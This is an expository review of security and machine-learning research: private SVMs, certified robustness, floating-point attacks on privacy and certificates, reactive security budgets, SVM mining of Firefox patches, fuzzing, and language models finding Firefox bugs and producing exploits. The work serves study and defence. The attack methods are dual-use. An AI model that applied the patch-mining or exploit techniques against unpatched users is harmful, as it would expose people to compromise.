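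3. The absolute changes in F weights add up to at most √F times the length of the change, so they total at most 4LCκ√F/n.

The method then adds independent Laplace noise to each weight. The density of this noise is proportional to exp(−|u|/λ), where λ is the scale. Moving the weights by a total of s changes the density of any output by a factor of at most exp(s/λ). Setting λ to 4LCκ√F/(βn) makes that factor at most exp(β), as the definition requires.

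With L = C = κ = 1, 100 features and 10,000 examples, one example can change the weights by at most 0.004 in total, and β = 0.1 requires noise of scale 0.04 on each weight. This noise typically shifts the score of any single item by up to about 0.06, where scores lie between −1 and 1. That is tolerable unless many items are close to the decision boundary. The paper's usefulness guarantee is much more conservative because it covers all items at once. If a single feature can be as large as 1, the guarantee requires about 580,000 examples to ensure, with 95% probability, that noise changes no score by more than 0.1.

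### Kernels with infinitely many features

When a kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, the bound with √F is useless and there is no finite list of weights to publish. The second method avoids both problems by using random features, a technique that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht developed to speed up learning on large datasets. It applies to kernels that depend only on the difference between two items, such as the Gaussian (RBF) kernel. The Fourier transform of such a kernel acts as a probability distribution. The method draws random vectors from this distribution and describes each item by the sines and cosines of its dot products with them. Dot products between these new descriptions approximate the kernel, and the approximation improves with the number of vectors.

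The owner then uses the first method, training an SVM on the new features and adding Laplace noise to its weights. The owner must also publish the random vectors, but these reveal nothing about the training data because they don't depend on it. Using more vectors brings the result closer to the original SVM but also requires more weights and more noise. When Rubinstein and colleagues balance the two effects, the achievable β is roughly proportional to 1/(ε³n), so halving the permitted error while keeping the same privacy takes about eight times as much data.

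Kamalika Chaudhuri and Claire Monteleoni had already produced a private version of logistic regression, a related way of learning a linear classifier. Their results require a smooth loss function and a finite number of features. The standard SVM loss has a kink, and the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, so Rubinstein's methods cover cases that theirs do not. For accuracy, Chaudhuri and Monteleoni bound the classifier's expected loss, while Rubinstein and colleagues bound how far the private classifier's scores are from the ordinary SVM's. Being close in score implies being close in expected loss, so if the ordinary SVM has a high expected loss, the private one will too.

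### Where accuracy and privacy conflict

No method can avoid the trade-off entirely. Suppose that two databases differ in one example and their SVMs have scores more than 2ε apart. When a useful method runs on the first database, it must produce an output within ε of the first SVM with probability at least 1 − δ. When it runs on the second, it can produce such an output with probability at most δ, because no output is within ε of both SVMs. Some output must therefore be at least (1 − δ)/δ times as likely under one database as under the other, so β must be at least ln((1 − δ)/δ). For δ = 0.05, β must be at least 2.9, which is far weaker privacy than β = 0.1.

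The paper constructs such a pair of databases for a linear SVM, but only for ε below √C/(2n). With C = 1 and n = 10,000 examples, that is 0.00005, about a thousandth of the typical shift in the earlier example. For Gaussian kernels, the paper constructs larger sets of databases with well-separated SVMs, and the lower bound on β grows without limit as the kernel gets narrower. This bound also applies only at extreme accuracy, for ε below C/(4n). These results prove that the conflict exists, but they establish little about the accuracy that most users would want, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

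### From evasion to certified robustness

An evader tries to find the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Certified robustness gives the defender a guaranteed lower bound on that distance. With each prediction, the system reports a radius within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. For a linear classifier, the radius is the distance to the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where b is a constant offset. For neural networks, the exact distance is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers prove a smaller radius instead.

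A common method, randomised smoothing, resembles the private SVM in that it uses noise to limit the effect of a small change. One early version took its proof from differential privacy. The system adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁)]

E₀ and E₁ are cautious estimates of the winning class's and the runner-up's shares of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64.

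Rubinstein and colleagues at Melbourne have worked on enlarging these radii and on certifying other kinds of change. For sequences, where adding noise to each element makes little sense, they introduced a method in 2023 that deletes elements at random and certifies against a limited number of edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) develops smoothing by deletion with an adaptive deletion rate.

### Why a certificate may not mean security

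Rubinstein also co-authored a sharp criticism of the field. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same for nearby inputs, but the prediction may be wrong, and the input may already be the product of an attack. The paper's extreme example is a useless classifier that gives every input the same answer with 75% of the votes, and so certifies every input.

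How much this matters depends on what the defender can assume about the attacker. If an input has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker cannot have moved it further than that, then the attack did not change the prediction. The authors accept this. But a real attacker need not stay within that limit, and one who moves an input far enough into the wrong class can get a certificate for that class.

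Each certificate also applies to only one measure of change. If an image has 10,000 pixel values and a certified radius of 1 in straight-line distance, an attacker can leave the certified region by changing every value by just over 0.01. A rotated image may also fall outside the guarantee. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to trusted users.

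They consider the reply that a partial guarantee is still better than none, and answer that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other protections. This worry is plausible, but it depends on how people behave, which the paper doesn't measure. The technical objections are better supported.

### When computer arithmetic breaks the proof

Proofs about privacy and robustness usually assume exact real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. A standard 64-bit number can be 2000.1234567890003 or 2000.1234567890006, but not 2000.1234567890004. Ilya Mironov showed that these gaps undermine privacy based on Laplace noise, which the private SVM uses. An attacker deciding between two possible databases can subtract each database's true answer from the published answer and check whether the computer could have generated the remaining noise. If one of the noise values is impossible, the attacker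 knows that the other database is the real one.

In *Are We There Yet?* (2021), Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, including Rubinstein, carried out a similar attack on Gaussian noise, which developers often use to train neural networks privately. The attack succeeded in up to 92.56% of cases against such training. The researchers also examined the main remedy, which is to generate the noise without floating-point numbers. Those generators in effect toss a coin until it comes up heads, and larger noise takes more tosses, so an attacker who times the program can estimate the noise and subtract it. This timing attack worked up to 99.65% of the time against a private sum. The vulnerable code included software from Facebook and Google, and the suggested mitigations are only partial.

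Rounding can also make a certified radius slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited this by moving an input straight towards the boundary, almost exactly as far as the certificate allows, and then trying many neighbouring floating-point values until one changed the prediction. The success rate, which should have been zero, was over 50% for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear SVM on images of handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network. These figures count an attack as successful if ordinary software measures the change as within the radius. Under a stricter test that rules out rounding errors in that measurement, the rates were lower but still above zero.

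Many of these violations are tiny, but Jin and colleagues show that no fixed safety margin subtracted from each radius is enough to prevent them in general, because the error depends on the data and the model. Some attacks still worked with a margin of 0.1. Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, in which the computer tracks a range certain to contain the true value at every step. The system can then report the lower end of the final range as the radius.

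## Machine learning as a tool for defenders and attackers

The second half of the thesis turns from attacks on learners to uses of learning, first by a defender and then by an attacker.

### A game over a security budget

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) showed that, under certain conditions, a defender who reacts to attacks can do nearly as well as one who plans ahead, provided the defender learns from all past attacks. Security managers are often told to find weaknesses before attackers do, on the grounds that reacting means chasing the latest attack.

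Their defender is a company's chief information security officer, who has a fixed budget B and more weaknesses than the company can fix. A graph represents the company's systems. Each point in it is a state that the attacker can bring about, such as control of the web server, and carries a reward, which is what that state is worth to the attacker. Each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path from a fixed starting point. The attacker's payoff is the sum of the rewards along the path, and the attack a costs

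cost(a, d) = Σ over edges e in a of d(e)/w(e)

Here d(e) is the budget the defender puts on edge e, and w(e) is the edge's attack surface, a measure of how hard it is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare defending an edge to bricking up a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height.

The attacker's profit is payoff minus cost, and the return on attack (ROA) is payoff divided by cost. If the ROA is low enough, the attacker should put the effort elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker must go through a web server to reach a more valuable database. If the defender spends the whole budget on the database, the attacker can take the web server at no cost, and the ROA is infinite. If the defender spends it all on the web server, the attacker can continue to the database and get an ROA of 5. Splitting the budget evenly limits the ROA to 1.

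The two sides play many rounds. In each one, the defender sets the budget, then the attacker sees it and picks a path. The defender then learns which edges the attacker used and how large their attack surfaces are. The defender never learns the rewards, and doesn't know that an edge exists until the attacker uses it.

### Shifting the budget towards attacked edges

The defender gives each known edge a share of the budget proportional to

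(1/β)^(n(e)/w(e))

where n(e) is the number of past attacks that used the edge and β is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that three edges have w = 1, that attackers have used them four times, twice and once, and that 1/β is 1.5. The shares are then 57%, 26% and 17%. If the next attack uses the third edge, they become 53%, 23.5% and 23.5%. The defender has moved towards the latest attack but still spends most on the edge with the longest record. As the game goes on, the paper's formula for β brings 1/β closer to 1, so a single attack moves less of the budget.

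For any sequence of attacks, the attacker's average profit per round exceeds what the same attacks would have earned against the best fixed allocation by at most

B√(log|E|/2T) + B(log|E| + m)/T

|E| is the number of edges, T is the number of rounds, m is the average of 1/w over all the edges, and log is the natural logarithm. The proof needs every w to be at least 1. With B = 1, 100 edges, every w equal to 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.016 per round, in a game where no attack can cost the attacker more than 1. After only 100 rounds it is 0.21.

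The defender doesn't need to know the rewards because the same attacks earn the same payoff against either defence. When we subtract the attacker's profit under one defence from the profit under the other, the payoffs cancel and only the costs remain. The problem is then a standard one in online learning, the theory of repeated decisions. A known theorem about multiplicative updates gives most of the bound. The term with m accounts for the hidden edges. An edge that nobody has attacked has no budget on it, so the first attack through it costs the attacker nothing, but this can happen only once per edge.

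The result holds even though an attacker facing the fixed plan might have chosen different attacks, because an attacker who adapted to the plan would have earned at least as much from it. The reactive defender therefore also does nearly as well as the best plan does against its worst attacker.

A matching theorem says that the ROA against the reactive defender is at most 1 + α times the ROA against the best fixed plan, for any α above zero, once

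T ≥ [(13/√2)(1 + 1/α)W]² log|E|

W is the total attack surface of the edges that leave the starting point. For 100 edges and α = 0.1, the formula gives about 47,000 rounds when W = 1 and 4.7 million when W = 10. These are upper bounds, so the defender may well catch up sooner. But no reactive strategy can avoid a wait that grows like 1/α². Suppose the attacker tosses a coin each round to choose between two edges. Past attacks then don't help the defender predict the next one, while the best plan in hindsight puts everything on whichever edge happened to be attacked more often.

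### When reacting beats planning

The fixed plan in these theorems comes from a defender who knows the whole system. Real planners have to guess what attackers want, and a wrong guess can greatly increase the attacker's ROA. If only one of n identical-looking targets is worth anything, a planner who doesn't know which one it is has to split the budget equally among them. The attacker's ROA is then n times what it would be against an informed plan. The reactive defender learns which target is valuable by watching where the attacks go.

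A planner can also mistake the attacker's motive. Suppose the defender has a budget of 9 and there are two targets, worth 1 and 10 to the attacker. Spending the whole budget on the larger target limits the attacker's profit from either to 1. This is the best plan against an attacker who wants profit, but one who wants a high return on attack (ROA) will take the smaller target for free. The reactive method is the same for both attackers. It also saves money when attackers are badly informed, because the defender spends nothing on weaknesses that nobody exploits.

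Rubinstein writes in his abstract that the result "contradicts the conventional dogma" about reactive security. The paper itself makes the more careful claim that its conditions are sufficient for reactive security to compete.

### How realistic the conditions are

Barth and colleagues concede that reacting is a poor defence against catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no later round in which to use what it has learned. Their result is meant for losses a company can survive, such as stolen credit card numbers. This is the most serious restriction on the result, since the same company may face both kinds of loss and has to decide in advance which losses would be catastrophic.

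The defender must also be able to reallocate the budget without penalty. Managers can reassign staff from firewalls to databases fairly cheaply, but they can't cheaply undo a long contract or a product redesign.

The theorem also assumes that the defender sees every attack. It holds for any sequence of attacks, including decoys meant to draw the budget away, and the attacker pays the full cost of each decoy. But it gives no guarantee against an intruder who stays hidden or tampers with the logs. Because many real intruders try to do this, I would rank this condition second in importance, after the one about catastrophe.

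In the model, the attacker's costs rise in proportion to the defender's spending, so the defender can never close off an edge completely. A single patch, however, does nothing until it is finished, and then it blocks the attack. Barth and colleagues reply that a security officer oversees many such fixes at once, and that their combined effect is roughly gradual. They also cite evidence that people discover flaws in a given program at a roughly constant rate. This argument is reasonable for a large company's overall budget, but weaker for a small system with a few critical flaws.

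The benchmark is a plan that never changes. The authors say similar results hold against a planner who revises the allocation a fixed number of times. A planner who could foresee each attack would do far better than either.

### Finding security fixes in Firefox's public code

Firefox is an open-source browser, so anyone can read its code and follow the changes. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2011) studied what attackers could learn from those changes. At the time, Mozilla, which develops Firefox, kept reports of security flaws private. But its developers put the fixes into a public code repository, often weeks before users received them in an update. An attacker who recognised a fix could learn where the flaw was while nearly every user still had it.

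Mozilla relied on its security patches being hard to spot. During the life of Firefox 3, developers added 125 security patches and 14,416 others. At first, many of the security patches were easy to identify because their descriptions cited the number of a bug report that the public could not open. This clue alone identified a security patch on 260 of 300 days. After attackers noticed it, Mozilla began to disguise the descriptions.

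The researchers therefore assumed that Mozilla would disguise them perfectly, and trained an SVM on the remaining features: each patch's author, size and arrival time, and the type and location of the files it changed. They took the labels from Mozilla's announcements of past flaws. After each security update, they retrained the SVM, then used it to rank all the patches that had arrived since.

Over eight months, the top-ranked patch was a security fix on 34% of days. The researchers measured the harm by counting the days between an attacker's first discovery and the next security update. They also repeated the study on Firefox 3.5.

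| Version | Patches checked per day | Days of exposure added, SVM order | Days added, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 3 (8 months) | 1 | 89 | 47 |
| Firefox 3 (8 months) | 2 | 148 | 82 |
| Firefox 3.5 (5.5 months) | 1 | 97 | 25 |
| Firefox 3.5 (5.5 months) | 2 | 113 | 44 |

The SVM was a poor classifier. It gave most patches a score of about 0.01 whether or not they fixed a flaw, and no threshold separated the two groups. But an attacker needs only one security fix near the top of the list. Once developers added a fix that resembled earlier ones, that fix could stay near the top until the next update.

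The figures leave out the first 50 days, when the SVM had too little training data to be useful. They are also based on the assumption that the attacker recognises a security fix on reading it. The study did not test how hard it is to turn a fix into a working attack. The top-ranked patch fixed a severe flaw on only 14% of days.

Checking patches in random order worked surprisingly well, and it matched the SVM when the attacker examined seven or more patches a day. Most of the danger therefore came from publishing the fixes early, and the SVM mainly reduced the number of patches the attacker had to read. Disguising more of the metadata would not have helped much. The patch author's name was the most informative clue, but removing it cut the added exposure by only about eight days on average.

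Barth and colleagues recommended that developers keep security fixes in a private branch until the day of release. Volunteers who run daily builds of Firefox would then no longer test the fixes before release, so the researchers suggested using a group of trusted testers instead. A larger group would catch more mistakes but would be easier for an attacker to infiltrate.

### Learning where to look for bugs

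At Melbourne, Rubinstein turned to finding the flaws themselves. Much of this work is on fuzzing, which means automatically running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Testers usually judge a fuzzer by its coverage, the amount of code its inputs reach.

*Legion* (Liu, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) treats program testing as a series of decisions under uncertainty. The tool builds a tree of the paths a program has taken and records how often each branch has led to new paths. It divides its time between branches that have often led to new paths and branches it has barely tried. Like the reactive defender, it shifts effort in response to results, although the program under test does not adapt to it as an attacker would.

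The approach did not carry over easily to network servers, whose behaviour depends on earlier messages. In *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact* (2021), Liu, Pham and colleagues found that a version of Legion was clearly best in selected cases but brought no significant improvement overall. One likely reason is that the fuzzer managed only about 20 runs a second, hundreds of times fewer than fuzzers for simpler programs, so it had little data to learn from. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Gao and colleagues, also including Rubinstein, found that 61.7% of the barriers that stop a fuzzer's progress come from the design of the code that feeds inputs to the program, rather than from the search.

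*DynamiQ* (Yan, Murray and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the work wasted when many fuzzers run in parallel and explore the same code. It divides the program's functions among the fuzzers, grouping functions that call each other. Every two hours it rescores each function by how much code remains unexplored, how much progress the fuzzers have made recently, how long they have been stuck and how central the function is, then redraws the division.

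In tests on 18 programs, DynamiQ had the highest average coverage on 14. Its average gains over five other fuzzers ranged from 8.37% to 19.53%. Dividing the functions at random reduced coverage by 8.89%, which is good evidence that the method of division matters. DynamiQ also found nine previously unknown bugs in longer runs.

### AI and the gap between patch and release

Language models now find flaws that years of fuzzing missed. Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 after searching with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after searching with Claude Mythos Preview, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug* reports that Mozilla's security fixes rose from about 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

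Mozilla later rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs*. SecurityWeek had initially suspected that many were minor because the official advisory credited only three entries to Claude, but Mozilla had bundled many bugs into single entries. Still, Mozilla's Bobby Holley said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs.

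Mozilla recalls in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that only months earlier, AI-written bug reports had mostly wasted developers' time. PPC Land attributes much of the change to systems that let a model run code and discard any suspected bug it fails to reproduce.

Attackers can use the same abilities. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and produced 948 working exploits that give an intruder greater control of a machine.

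These developments change two conditions of the Firefox study. The SVM helped the attacker only when the attacker read fewer than seven patches a day, but a language model can read every patch. Security fixes were also rare, at about ten a month. Where developers still publish fixes before release, a sharp rise in the number of fixes makes them easier to find.

*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla moved to a faster release cycle in September 2026, which shortens users' wait for fixes, and that it keeps reports of fixed security bugs restricted until most users have updated. The restriction keeps the details of a flaw private but does not hide the fix, which is already in the public code. On Firefox 3, a patch description that cited a restricted report was the clue that worked on 260 of 300 days, and the SVM could rank new patches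 without the descriptions or the restricted reports.

Even a fix kept private until release becomes visible once the update ships. Barth and colleagues estimated that the quickest 80% of Firefox 3 users took 3.4 days on average to install an update. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has found signs that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 can use a Firefox patch to work out an attack on older versions. If models can do this within hours, a delay of a few days in updating leaves most users exposed.
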